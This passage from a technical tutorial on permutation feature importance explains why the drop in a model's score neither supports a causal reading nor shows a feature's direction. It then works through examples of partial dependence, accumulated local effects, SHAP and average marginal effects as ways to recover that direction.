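This conclusion about COMPAS depends on the assumption that at least one good model in the class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on proxies missing from the data. The same assumption applies to the other group of three features, but the chosen class may be too limited there. No model in it, however inaccurate, could have a reliance above 3.61 on those features, so COMPAS may rely on them more than any model in the class does.

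The results also have no direct causal meaning. The outcome was the COMPAS score, so they contain no evidence on whether race or sex affects reoffending. They don't show how much a defendant's race affected the score, either. Fisher and colleagues point out that prior misdemeanor convictions may be a proxy for race because of unequal arrest rates. If the police arrested some defendants more often because of their race, race affected those defendants' scores through their criminal records. Shuffling race leaves the records unchanged, so this effect would appear in the bar for the other group.

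### The best case for a causal reading

Under certain conditions, reliance does have a causal meaning. Fisher and colleagues prove this in their Proposition 19 for a feature *T* that is 1 for people who receive a treatment and 0 for everyone else. The other features, *C*, are background characteristics such as age. Each person has two potential outcomes, *Y*₁ with the treatment and *Y*₀ without it, and the treatment's effect on that person is *Y*₁ − *Y*₀. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, but it may be possible to estimate the average effect among people with the same background characteristics, called the conditional average treatment effect (CATE).

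The proposition uses squared error as the loss. It also requires that there is no unmeasured confounding, that every subgroup includes both treated and untreated people, and that the model is the true regression function, which gives the exact average outcome for every combination of *T* and *C*. Under these conditions:

reliance = 1 + (variance of *T* ÷ noise variance) × (*A*₀ + *A*₁)

*A*₁ = (average effect among the treated)² + variance of CATE among the treated

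*A*₀ is the same sum for the untreated. The noise variance is the average variance in the outcome among people with the same *T* and *C*.

If some people receive the treatment and others do not, a ratio above 1 proves that the treatment has an effect in at least some subgroups. A reader who knows the two variances can also calculate the effect's typical size, because *A*₀ and *A*₁ are the averages of the squared subgroup effects among the untreated and the treated.

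But different effects can produce the same ratio. Suppose half the people receive the treatment, so that *T* has a variance of 0.25, and the noise variance is 1. The table compares three possible worlds.

| World | Squared average effect | Variance of effects across subgroups | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0.25 × (1 + 1) = 1.5 |
| Everyone loses 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0.25 × (1 + 1) = 1.5 |
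| Half gain 1 and half lose 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 + 0.25 × (1 + 1) = 1.5 |

We can easily check these results without the formula. Shuffling gives half the people the wrong treatment value. Their predictions move up or down by 1, which raises their expected squared error from 1 to 2. For the other half it stays at 1, so the average is 1.5.

If higher outcomes are better, a health service should treat everyone in the first world, no one in the second, and only those who benefit in the third. The treatment's bar on an importance chart would be the same length in all three.

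In the third scenario, the ratio is 1.5 only if the background characteristics identify who gains and who loses. If that depends instead on an unmeasured gene that is equally common in every subgroup, the average effect is zero in each subgroup. The ratio is then 1, which means the treatment has no importance even though it changes every person's outcome by 1.

The ratio also depends on how common the treatment is. If everyone would gain 1 from it but only 10 percent receive it, the variance of *T* is 0.09 and the ratio falls to 1.18. With an effect of 1.5, the ratio would be about 1.41, still below the ratio of 1.5 for a treatment that has an effect of 1 and is given to half of the people. Less noise raises the ratio. In the first world, a noise variance of 0.25 would double the ratio to 3.

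### What the assumptions require

No unmeasured confounding, which Fisher and colleagues call conditional ignorability, means that among people with the same background characteristics, those who receive the treatment and those who don't have the same distribution of potential outcomes, the outcomes each person would have with and without the treatment. A randomized experiment achieves this by design. Raskutti and colleagues prove that if chance determines a feature's values, the feature is associated with the outcome if and only if changing it would alter the distribution of outcomes.

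Most importance charts use records of ordinary events, where people act for reasons rather than at random. If an airport gives favored flights the nearer gates, as Lemay and Bastin suspect, the assumption of no unmeasured confounding fails unless the features also include whatever makes a flight favored. If certain flights always use the same gates, the data contain no comparable flights with a different walking time, so the requirement that every subgroup include both treated and untreated cases also fails.

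The background characteristics should also come before the treatment. This is difficult in a chart with a bar for every feature, because some features usually influence others. In the stroke example, taking the drug comes before blood pressure, so the analyst can treat the drug as a background characteristic when studying the effect of blood pressure. But the analyst can't treat blood pressure as one when studying the drug, because the drug works by changing it. A causal reading may therefore be justified for one bar but wrong for another.

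The requirement that the model match the true regression function is even harder to meet. High accuracy is not enough, because models with almost the same error can rely on a feature to different degrees. Fisher and colleagues tested whether model class reliance could make up for an imperfect model. They simulated outcomes with an increasingly curved relation to two features, fitted straight-line models, and checked how often 95 percent intervals contained the true function's reliance.

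Intervals based on model class reliance still worked at moderate curvature, where ordinary bootstrap intervals had begun to fail. Both failed at stronger curvature. The model class reliance intervals were also two to four times as wide as the bootstrap intervals. Larger samples generally made the failures worse, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

Many charts fall outside the proposition for simpler reasons. It covers only a yes-or-no treatment and squared error, but Celeste and colleagues, for example, measured the importance of bacterial abundances with balanced accuracy. An effect that never moves a prediction across the threshold would also leave balanced accuracy unchanged.

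Researchers often draw conclusions about the world from explanations of models. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reviews business research that used SHAP or LIME, two methods that attribute individual predictions to features. In 97.8 percent of the papers, the researchers interpreted the results as evidence of how strongly features influence the outcome, and in 75.4 percent they interpreted the direction of the influence. One claim the review calls controversial is that feature rankings give policymakers evidence for strategies to improve an outcome. The review did not cover permutation importance, but permutation charts also rank features, so readers can easily interpret them the same way.

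An analyst who can defend all the assumptions of Proposition 19 does not need permutation importance to study a treatment. The same model can predict each person's outcome with and without the treatment, and the difference between the two predictions estimates the average effect for people with that background. Unlike the reliance ratio, this estimate distinguishes the three worlds.

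## Why the drop does not show direction

In the last section, a treatment that helped everyone had the same bar as one that harmed everyone. The problem extends beyond causal effects to the model's own behavior, because the drop does not show whether raising a feature raises or lowers the prediction.

Lemay and Bastin mention this limitation when they describe their method. *Hollow-tree super* illustrates it with the Iris data set, a standard collection of flower measurements. Petal width had the largest permutation importance, but the result did not show whether petal width was more predictive of the positive or the negative outcome. A short proof shows that the limitation applies to every model and every score.

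### Reversing a feature's scale

In the earlier example with six cases, the model predicts positive if the feature's value is above 5. Suppose someone replaces each value with 10 minus that value and changes the rule to "positive if below 5".

| Case | Label | Own value | Own value, reversed | Prediction | Shuffle A | Shuffle A, reversed | Prediction after shuffle A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
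| 1 | positive | 9 | 1 | positive | 3 | 7 | negative |
| 2 | positive | 7 | 3 | positive | 9 | 1 | positive |
| 3 | positive | 3 | 7 | negative | 1 | 9 | negative |
| 4 | negative | 6 | 4 | positive | 7 | 3 | positive |
| 5 | negative | 2 | 8 | negative | 6 | 4 | positive |
| 6 | negative | 1 | 9 | negative | 2 | 8 | negative |

The two versions of the model make the same predictions as each other, both before and after the shuffle, so balanced accuracy falls from 0.667 to 0.333 in both. But high values of the feature lead to a positive prediction in the original version and a negative one in the reversed version.

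To prove this in general, let *f*(*x*, *c*) be the model's prediction for a case with the value *x* for the feature and the values *c* for all the others. The reversed feature is *z* = −*x*, and the adjusted model is:

*g*(*z*, *c*) = *f*(−*z*, *c*)

If a shuffle gives case *i* the value that belonged to case *j*, the adjusted model predicts:

*g*(*z*ⱼ, *c*ᵢ) = *f*(*x*ⱼ, *c*ᵢ)

This is what the original model predicts after the same shuffle. When *j* = *i*, the equation also covers the intact data. Both versions therefore make the same predictions, so the drop in any score is the same, as are its average over many shuffles and its standard deviation. But if *f* rises with *x*, *g* falls with *z*.

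An airport could store a flight number's record as the share of its past flights that were late or as the share that were on time. The two columns would have opposite effects but bars of the same length, so any rule that reads direction from bar length would be wrong for one of them.

If analysts reverse a column, refitting usually adjusts the model without manual changes. In an ordinary linear regression, the coefficient changes sign and the predictions stay the same. A decision tree makes the same splits with the left and right branches swapped, though it may break ties differently.

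The proof also works for any one-to-one relabelling of the feature's values, as long as the model first converts the new labels back into the old ones. For example, if an analyst numbered the days of the week alphabetically instead of from Monday to Sunday, the importance would stay the same, even though raising the feature from 1 to 2 would now mean moving from Friday to Monday. Permutation importance does not use the order of a feature's values, so it also works for features whose values have no order, such as the airline.

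*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) describes the same property in SAGE, a related method that uses Shapley values to divide a model's predictive power among its features. SAGE values stay the same if an analyst applies an invertible function to a feature and the model undoes it before predicting.

### Three classifiers with the same bar

Features can also have equal bars even though they affect predictions in different ways. In Lemay and Bastin's flight records, punctuality was worse when precipitation was high, visibility was low, or temperatures were extremely high or low.

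Suppose three classifiers each use one of these features to predict delays for the same 1,000 flights, of which 100 were delayed. The table gives invented counts of flights with low, middle and high values of each feature.

| Feature | Classifier predicts a delay when the value is | Delayed flights (low, middle, high) | Punctual flights (low, middle, high) | Expected drop in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
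| Precipitation | high | 10, 10, 80 | 400, 410, 90 | 0.35 |
| Visibility | low | 80, 10, 10 | 90, 410, 400 | 0.35 |
| Temperature | low or high | 40, 20, 40 | 45, 810, 45 | 0.35 |

Each classifier correctly predicts 80 of the delays and raises 90 false alarms. These counts give the same confusion matrix as in the section on balanced accuracy, so shuffling lowers each classifier's score from 0.85 to an expected 0.50, as it did there.

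The variation between shuffles is also the same, because it depends only on how many of the 170 values that lead to a prediction of "delayed" land on delayed flights. The standard deviation is about 0.020 for each feature, so whiskers would not help distinguish the classifiers. Neither would accuracy or F1, which depend only on the confusion matrix.

Temperature's effect has no single direction. A rise from low to middle changes the prediction from "delayed" to "on time", and a further rise to high changes it back. The month could have a similar effect, since punctuality in the flight records dipped in both summer and winter.

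### When the effect depends on another feature

A feature can also raise the prediction in some cases and lower it in others because of an interaction, where its effect depends on the value of another feature. Suppose two independent features are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is positive when they have the same sign. For example, one feature could be whether a plane takes off toward the east (+1) or the west (−1), and the other whether the wind comes from the east (+1) or the west (−1). The label is then positive when the plane has a headwind.

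A model that applies this rule has a balanced accuracy of 1. After the analyst shuffles the first feature, each case has an even chance of receiving the correct sign. The model then correctly classifies, on average, half of the positives and half of the negatives, so the expected drop is 0.5. Shuffling the second feature produces the same expected drop.

Raising the first feature from −1 to +1 changes the prediction from negative to positive when the second feature is +1, and from positive to negative when the second is −1. Both features are essential to the model, but neither shifts the prediction in the same direction in every case.

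Averaging over the cases gives a single answer that depends on how often each case occurs. *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (2024) makes this point using the same rule, with a second feature that can take any value in a range. The table gives results for three ranges in which all values are equally likely. The first feature is still +1 or −1 with equal probability.

| Range of second feature | Share predicted positive if first is −1 | Share predicted positive if first is +1 | Average effect of raising the first | Expected drop from shuffling the first |
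|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | +0.50 | 0.5 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −3 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.5 |

The drop is always 0.5 because a shuffled case has an even chance of receiving the correct sign, whatever the value of its second feature. The same drop can therefore occur whether the feature's average effect is positive, negative, or zero.

### How squaring removes the sign

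For a linear model, the direction of a feature's effect is the sign of its coefficient. The formula for the drop, given in the section on correlated features, contains the square of the coefficient, so the drop does not depend on the sign.

Suppose the outcome follows this formula, where the noise averages zero whatever the values of the features:

outcome = β × feature + contribution of the other features + noise

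If the model is the true regression function, its error on an intact case is just the noise. Shuffling replaces the case's own value *x* with a value *x′* from another case, so the error becomes:

noise + β(*x* − *x′*)

The squared error is then:

noise² + 2β × noise × (*x* − *x′*) + β²(*x* − *x′*)²

The first term is the squared error before shuffling. The second averages zero because the noise does. In the third, the expected squared difference between two independent values is twice the variance of the feature. With squared error as the loss, the drop in performance is the rise in error:

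expected drop = 2β² × variance of the feature

With a variance of 1, coefficients of 3 and −3 both give a drop of 18.

The drop also does not show direction in models that add up a separate curve for each feature. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* proves that the drop in these models is twice the variance of the feature's contribution, and this variance stays the same when the curve is turned upside down. Squaring likewise removes the sign of the effects in Proposition 19.

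Fisher and colleagues also have a formula for linear models that differ from the true regression function. Written as a difference in squared error, it is:

expected drop = 2β × covariance of the feature with (outcome − contribution of the other features)

Here β and the contribution of the other features come from the model, while the covariance uses the actual outcomes. It is positive if high values of the feature tend to occur with high values of the part of the outcome that the model's other features leave unexplained.

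The drop is therefore positive when the coefficient and the covariance are both positive or both negative. A positive drop shows that the model uses the feature in the direction that fits the data, but not which direction that is.

### Drops for each class

Analysts can calculate the drop separately for each class, and readers may hope that these class-specific drops show the direction. The random forest package described in R Documentation's *Extract variable importance measure* has an option to calculate them. By default, the package divides each importance by its "standard error", so its figures are not in units of accuracy.

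For each of the three weather classifiers, the true positive rate again drops by 0.63 and the true negative rate by 0.07. This difference comes only from the class sizes. A reader who took it to mean that high values lead to a prediction of "delayed" would be right for precipitation, wrong for visibility and half right for temperature.

In the simulation by Janitza and colleagues, where shuffling worsened predictions more in the smaller class, all 15 features with a real effect had a higher mean in the same class. If the researchers had instead lowered the means in that class by the same amounts, the class-wise importances would have been the same apart from random variation, because reversing the features' scales would have made the new data like the original.

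Counting the positive predictions before and after the shuffle does not show the direction of a feature's effect either. For each weather classifier, the count stays at 170. The count can change when features interact, as in the earlier example of a classifier that predicts positive only if two features are both high. Shuffling one of those features reduces the count from 170 to about 29, but it would do the same if the classifier required both features to be low.

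The reversal proof shows that no method can find the direction of a feature's effect from only the labels and the predictions before and after the shuffle, because these are identical for the feature and its reversed version. Finding the direction requires comparing the predictions with the feature's values, for example in a plot, or examining the model itself, for example its coefficients.

### What a negative drop means

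A negative drop means that the model scored better after the shuffle, not that the feature lowers the model's predictions. The two are easy to confuse, especially on a chart where some bars point left and others right.

Most small negative drops are due to chance. Suppose a classifier uses one feature, unrelated to the label, on 1,000 cases. 100 of the cases are positive, and the classifier predicts "positive" for 170. Its balanced accuracy varies around 0.5 from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 0.02. Even with enough repetitions to remove the shuffling noise, the feature's drop will be negative about half the time, and values down to −0.04 are not unusual.

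A large negative drop can mean that the model uses the feature the wrong way round for the data at hand. Suppose the true coefficient is β, but the model has −β and is otherwise correct. The covariance in the formula by Fisher and colleagues is then β × the variance of the feature, so:

expected drop = 2 × (−β) × β × variance = −2β² × variance of the feature

The table gives examples for a feature with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The errors exclude the noise, which is the same throughout.

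| True coefficient | Model's coefficient | Squared error, intact | Squared error, shuffled | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| −3 | −3 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | −3 | 36 | 18 | −18 |
| −3 | 3 | 36 | 18 | −18 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The model's coefficient is negative in one of the rows with a positive drop and in one of the rows with a negative drop. A model that uses the feature in the wrong direction does better with random values, because the real values push its predictions the wrong way more consistently.

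The model would do better still if it ignored the feature, as the last row shows. Fisher and colleagues prove more generally that a class of models contains one that doesn't rely on the feature and predicts at least as well as the one that misuses it, if the best model in the class relies on the feature, reliance changes smoothly with the model's parameters, and the loss is convex in those parameters. A training algorithm that works well should therefore seldom produce a model that misuses a feature on the data it was trained on.

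The problem is more likely when the scoring data differ from the training data. For example, an analyst might train a model on a file that records how many minutes early the previous flight left, then score it on one that records how many minutes late. The relationship between a feature and the label can also reverse over time or between places.

A mistake in the labels can have the same effect. If a test file has "delayed" and "on time" swapped, the balanced accuracy of all three weather classifiers falls from 0.85 to 0.15. Shuffling raises the expected value to 0.50, so the drop is −0.35 for precipitation, visibility and temperature. The negative sign shows that something is wrong with the data or the model, but again it does not distinguish the three directions.

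The choice of score can also cause a negative drop, as in the earlier example where shuffling a feature raised accuracy but lowered balanced accuracy. A second score is therefore worth checking before deciding that a feature harms the model.

### How published studies interpret negative values

*Modelling predicts differences in chimeric antigen receptor T-cell signalling*, a study of immune cells engineered to attack cancer, states that permutation importance scores "cannot be negative" because shuffling is highly unlikely to improve a model's performance. But shuffling a feature with little or no importance often improves performance, and shuffle B in the six-case example improved the score even though the feature was useful. The study used scikit-learn, which keeps the sign of the drop and so could have returned negative values.

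*Evaluation of walking activity and gait to identify physical and mental fatigue* computes permutation importance from balanced accuracy, with five shuffles per feature. It correctly explains that a negative value means the model improved when the feature was shuffled. A negative importance for step length, for example, would not mean that people with longer steps were less tired.

The study averages each feature's importance over four classifiers, which can hide differences between them. Drops of 0.06, 0.02, −0.03 and −0.05 average to zero, as do four drops of zero. Reporting the four values separately would show whether the classifiers don't use the feature or whether it helps some and hurts others.

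*Repeated Internal Validation and Interpretation of Models Predicting Surgery*, a study of patients with knee injuries, shuffled each feature three times in each of 50 validation sets and measured the drop in the area under two performance curves. It takes a drop near or below zero to mean that the feature makes little measurable contribution. That is reasonable for small negative values, but a large negative value that recurred across the validation sets would mean that the feature was making the predictions worse.

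### Absolute values in H2O

Some software removes the sign of the drop. The documentation page *Permutation Variable Importance* for H2O, a machine-learning platform, defines importance as the absolute difference between the metric before and after shuffling a feature. One available metric is the mean per-class error, which equals 1 minus balanced accuracy when there are two classes.

With this definition, the expected bar for the weather classifiers is about 0.35 whether the test labels are correct or swapped, so the reader cannot tell whether a model benefits from a feature or would do better with random values. The chart loses this useful warning but no information about direction, because the sign never contained any.

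Taking absolute values also lengthens the bars of unimportant features, because positive and negative drops no longer cancel. For the classifier whose only feature is unrelated to the label, a single shuffle gives an average bar of about 0.02 instead of zero. Averaging more shuffles would not bring this to zero if we take the absolute value of each drop before averaging. In the six-case example, the average over all 720 shuffles is 0.167 with signed drops and 0.200 with absolute values.

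H2O shuffles each column only once by default, so a user cannot see how much a bar varies without requesting more shuffles. To recover the sign of the change in score, an analyst can shuffle the column, score the model on the altered table, and subtract the new score from the original. Anyone presenting an H2O chart should label the bars as absolute values, because otherwise readers may conclude from the lack of negative bars that every feature helps.

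### What the drop does establish

Suppose the analyst scores the same cases before and after shuffling one feature, and the model always gives the same prediction for the same inputs. If the score rises or falls after even a single shuffle, at least one prediction must have changed. Only the shuffled feature was different, so some of the model's predictions depend on it.

The drop also sets a minimum for the number of predictions that changed. With 100 positives and 900 negatives, one changed prediction moves balanced accuracy by at most 0.005, so a drop of 0.35 requires at least 70 changes. The actual number can be much higher because some changes correct earlier errors. For each weather classifier, an average shuffle changes about 282 of the 1,000 predictions, about 204 from right to wrong and 78 from wrong to right.

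If the drop is positive on average and too large to be due to chance, the model's predictions depend on the feature, and the model scores better on these data when each case has its own value of the feature than when the values are shuffled.

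## How to find the direction

An analyst can compare a feature's values with the labels to find the direction in the data, or with the predictions to find the direction in the model. The analyst also has to decide whether to hold the other features fixed, because doing so can reverse the sign.

### One feature with two signs

Suppose two features, A and B, determine an outcome exactly:

outcome = 2B − A

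Features A and B are normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. For example, A could be the number of staff at the gate, B the number of passengers and the outcome the flight's delay, all on a standardized scale. Passengers lengthen the delay and staff shorten it, but the airport assigns more staff to fuller flights.

A's coefficient is −1, but its covariance with the outcome is positive:

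covariance of A with the outcome = 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6

Flights with more staff have longer delays on average because they also have more passengers, so the raw association is positive. Among flights with the same number of passengers, those with more staff have shorter delays, so the adjusted association is negative. For B, both associations are positive.

| Question | Answer for A |
|---|---|
| Do flights with more staff have longer delays on average? | Yes, by 0.6 per unit of staff |
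| Do they have longer delays than flights with equally many passengers and fewer staff? | No, the delays are shorter by 1 per unit |
| If a model has learned the formula, what happens to its prediction when only A rises by one unit? | It falls by 1 |
| Would adding staff lengthen delays? | That depends on why A and B are correlated |

If passenger numbers determine staffing, adding a unit of staff doesn't change the number of passengers, so it shortens the delay by 1. But suppose the same formula describes weight gain, where A is exercise and B is food intake, and each extra unit of exercise makes people eat 0.8 units more. An extra unit of exercise then lowers weight gain by 1 directly and raises it by 1.6 through food, so weight gain rises by 0.6 overall.

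For a model that has learned the formula, permutation importance with squared error is 2 for A and 8 for B. These values aren't enough to answer any of the four questions.

### Comparing the classes

The simplest tool is to compare a feature's mean among the positives with its mean among the negatives. This requires no model and gives the raw direction in the data. If π is the share of positives and the label is 1 or 0, then:

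covariance of feature and label = π(1 − π) × (mean among positives − mean among negatives)

The difference in means therefore has the same sign as the covariance. If we call a flight "delayed" when the outcome is above 0, the mean of A is 0.36 among delayed flights and −0.36 among the rest. A reader who mistook this difference for an adjusted direction would conclude that staff cause delays.

Comparing the means can also miss a relation that changes direction. In the earlier example of three weather classifiers, 47 percent of flights were late at low temperatures, 2 percent at moderate ones and 47 percent at high ones, so the two means could be identical. Dividing the flights into temperature bands reveals the pattern.

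Using the model's predictions instead of the labels does not adjust the comparison for other features. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) discusses marginal plots, which show the average prediction among cases with similar values of a feature. The marginal plot for A rises by 0.6 per unit, even if the model has learned the coefficient of −1, because B rises along with A.

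The same mixing can almost erase an effect. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) gives an example of two highly correlated features with equally strong, opposite effects. If the effects are +1 and −1 and the correlation is 0.9, the raw slope for the second feature is only 0.9 − 1 = −0.1.

### The sign of a regression coefficient

A regression coefficient is the change in the prediction when one feature rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. In logistic regression, the change is in the log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), and the probability *p* moves in the same direction. If the regression fits the data well, the coefficient's sign gives the adjusted direction in the data. It also gives the direction in the model if the regression is the model in question, but not if the model is a forest and the regression was fitted alongside it.

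Zhu and Apley call this the feature's direct effect on the prediction, and note that it does not depend on how strongly the features are correlated. They warn against reading it as a causal effect. For example, boiled citrus juice did not protect sailors from scurvy, because boiling breaks down the vitamin C. A regression of scurvy on citrus consumption that leaves out vitamin C might still suggest that citrus itself prevents the disease.

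A coefficient's sign depends on which other features are in the regression. A's coefficient is −1 with B included and +0.6 without it.

The sign can also depend on the fitting method. Ridge regression minimizes the mean squared error plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. In the example, A's coefficient rises to zero at λ = 0.6 and is positive for larger penalties. At λ = 1, it is 0.07 and B's is 0.57. This model predicts a longer delay when A rises and B stays fixed, although the adjusted association in the data is negative. Tools that examine only the model will correctly show its positive direction, but a reader would be wrong to apply that direction to the data.

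A single coefficient cannot describe a U-shaped effect. If the regression includes a product of two features, each feature's own coefficient gives that feature's effect only where the other equals zero.

### Partial dependence and individual curves

For a model without readable coefficients, the analyst can change the feature and watch the predictions. Partial dependence sets the feature to one value *x* in every case, keeps each case's other features *c*ᵢ, and averages the *n* predictions:

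partial dependence at *x* = (1 ÷ *n*) × [*f*(*x*, *c*₁) + *f*(*x*, *c*₂) + … + *f*(*x*, *c*ₙ)]

Repeating this for a range of values gives a curve. In the example, the average of 2*b*ᵢ − *x* falls by 1 for each unit of *x*, so the curve shows the model's adjusted direction.

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed plotting a separate curve for each case. The partial dependence curve is the average of these individual conditional expectation curves. To show what the average can hide, they generated 1,000 cases with three independent features, each between −1 and 1:

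outcome = 0.2*X*₁ + *sX*₂ + noise

The slope *s* is −5 when *X*₃ is negative and +5 otherwise. A model that has learned this formula makes these average predictions:

| Group | Prediction at *X*₂ = −1 | Prediction at *X*₂ = 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X*₃ negative | 5 | −5 | −10 |
| *X*₃ zero or positive | −5 | 5 | +10 |
| All cases | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Goldstein and colleagues fitted a boosted tree model whose partial dependence curve for *X*₂ was nearly flat, while the individual curves formed a clear X. Under the formula, shuffling *X*₂ raises the expected squared error from 1 to about 17.7. Increasing *X*₁ always raises the prediction, but shuffling it adds only 0.03 to the error, so it would have almost no bar in an importance chart.

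A milder version of this occurred in a random forest that predicted Boston house prices. The average curve for the age of the homes was almost flat, with perhaps a slight decline. Coloring the individual curves by the number of rooms showed that predicted prices tended to rise with age in areas with larger homes and fall in areas with smaller ones.

Individual curves are easier to compare if they all start from zero, because this removes differences in level. Goldstein and colleagues also plot the slope of each curve. If the feature has no interactions in the model, all the slope curves are identical.

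Both kinds of curve can mislead when features are correlated because, like shuffling, they use combinations of feature values that rarely or never occur. Apley tested this with 200 cases in which two features were almost equal and the outcome was the first feature plus the square of the second. A tree's partial dependence for the first feature was much too high at small values because the average included predictions for cases with a small first feature and a large second one. In a noisier version with 50 neural networks, many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

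### Accumulated local effects

Accumulated local effects plots avoid most of this extrapolation. The analyst moves each case's value across a short interval, as in the importance measure built on these plots, and averages the changes in prediction within each interval. The analyst then adds up these averages from left to right and subtracts a constant so that the curve has a mean of zero.

In the example, the change for one case is:

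(2*b* − upper end) − (2*b* − lower end) = −(width of the interval)

B cancels because the same case appears on both sides of the subtraction. The curve therefore falls by 1 per unit of A, while the marginal plot, which compares different cases, rises by 0.6. In Apley's tests with trees and neural networks, these curves stayed close to the true effects. They also require only two predictions per case, compared with 50 for a partial dependence curve with 50 points.

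The curve is still an average, so it can also hide opposite effects. In the example by Goldstein and colleagues, it would be flat for *X*₂ too. When features are both correlated and interacting, it can differ from partial dependence. Apley considers a model that multiplies two normally distributed features with a correlation of ρ:

partial dependence of *x*₁ = 0

accumulated local effect of *x*₁ = ½ρ(*x*₁² − 1)

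The second formula in Apley's paper is missing the ½ that follows from the paper's definition. With a correlation of 0.8, the second curve falls from 1.2 at *x*₁ = −2 to −0.4 at 0, then rises back to 1.2 at 2. Because *x*₂ usually has the same sign as *x*₁, raising *x*₁ usually raises the product when *x*₁ is positive and lowers it when *x*₁ is negative. Apley thinks that neither curve is clearly the better summary, and that nobody should interpret either without also looking at the interaction.

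The method can add up the changes only if the feature's values have an order. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) notes that categories usually have no natural order, so a feature such as the airline has no upward direction. The analyst can compare the average predictions for particular airlines instead.

### SHAP values plotted against feature values

SHAP divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the features. The calculation adds features one at a time to a set of known features and records how the expected prediction changes. A feature's SHAP value is its average change over all possible orders. For a linear model with independent features, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives:

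SHAP value = coefficient × (feature's value − feature's mean)

If a feature in a linear model has a coefficient of −1 and a mean of 0, a case with a value of −2 has a SHAP value of +2. The plus sign means that this value moves the case's prediction above the average, even though raising the feature lowers the prediction. The slope of the SHAP values plotted against the feature values shows the direction. The common summary plot has one dot per case, colored by the feature's value. If the direction is negative, high feature values appear on the left and low ones on the right.

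Software often ranks features by the mean absolute SHAP value, which does not show direction because it would be the same for a coefficient of +1 as for −1. Averaging the signed values does not help, because for a linear model they cancel to zero.

When features are correlated, one has to choose between two versions of SHAP. The marginal version fills in the unknown features with values from all cases, while the conditional version uses only values that are plausible given the known features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues for the marginal version when the question is about the model and the conditional version when it is about relationships in the data. The marginal version can again require extrapolation, as *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows with two correlated features.

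For the model that has learned 2B − A, the two versions give A different signs:

marginal SHAP value of A = −A

conditional SHAP value of A = 0.4B − 0.2A

B averages 0.8A among cases with a given A, so the conditional value averages 0.32A − 0.2A = 0.12A. The marginal plot slopes down and the conditional plot slopes slightly up, so a caption should identify the plot as marginal or conditional.

Interactions can make SHAP values slope the wrong way even when the features are independent. Suppose a model predicts *X* × *G*, where *X* has a mean of 0 and *G* is 4 for half the cases and −1 for the other half. The SHAP value of *X* is ½*X*(1.5 + *G*), which is 2.75*X* when *G* is 4 and 0.25*X* when *G* is −1. Both slope upward, although raising *X* lowers the prediction when *G* is −1. This happens because every SHAP value of *X* includes the expected prediction over both groups, which rises with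 *X*.

A doctor reading such a plot may want to know how a patient's predicted risk would change if their blood pressure rose. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose that providers attach a card to each explanation stating what users can and cannot conclude from it. Their card for SHAP includes a check on whether the values connect to the prediction, which is possible only if the model has no strong interactions.

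The sign of a SHAP value can also depend on the scale of the model's output. According to *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021), a SHAP value near the feature's mean can be negative for a model's linear score and positive for the probability calculated from it. This is another reason to read the slope rather than the sign of individual values.

### Average marginal effects

The average marginal effect is a single number whose sign gives the model's adjusted direction. The analyst estimates how fast each case's prediction changes as the feature rises from its actual value, then averages these slopes. For a yes-or-no feature, the analyst instead subtracts each case's prediction with "no" from its prediction with "yes" and averages the differences.

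For a numeric feature, small steps keep the altered cases close to real ones. But a tree-based model's predictions change only where the feature crosses a split, so a very small step gives a slope of zero for almost every case. The analyst has to use a larger step and report its size, such as a quarter of the feature's standard deviation.

The average is −1 for A in the airport example and 0 for *X*₂ in the example with opposite groups. It is also close to zero for many U-shaped effects.

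When effects differ between cases, the sign of the average effect can depend on the scale. Suppose a feature raises the log-odds from 4 to 6 in half the cases and lowers them from 0 to −1 in the other half. The log-odds rise by 0.5 on average. The probability rises from 0.982 to 0.998 in the first half but falls from 0.500 to 0.269 in the second, so it falls by 0.108 on average.

The table collects the results for A, assuming that the model has learned the formula.

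| Tool | Result for A | Direction it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means between classes | Positive | Raw, in the data |
| Marginal plot of predictions | +0.6 per unit | Raw, in the model |
| Regression on A and B | −1 | Adjusted, in the data |
| Partial dependence and individual curves | −1 per unit | Adjusted, in the model |
| Accumulated local effects | −1 per unit | Adjusted, in the model |
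| Marginal SHAP, slope | −1 | Adjusted, in the model |
| Conditional SHAP, average slope | +0.12 | A mixture of raw and adjusted |
| Average marginal effect | −1 | Adjusted, in the model |

### The φ-table

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, propose listing a direction next to each feature's importance. They rank the features by mean absolute SHAP value, then fit a linear regression to the model's predictions using only the top few features, with everything standardized. The table gives each coefficient with a confidence interval. It also reports how much of the variation in the predictions the regression accounts for (fidelity) and how stable the coefficients are when the cases are resampled.

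Their proof that importance and direction can come apart uses a model with two independent features, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The first is symmetric around zero:

prediction = *a*(*X*₁² − 1) + *cX*₂

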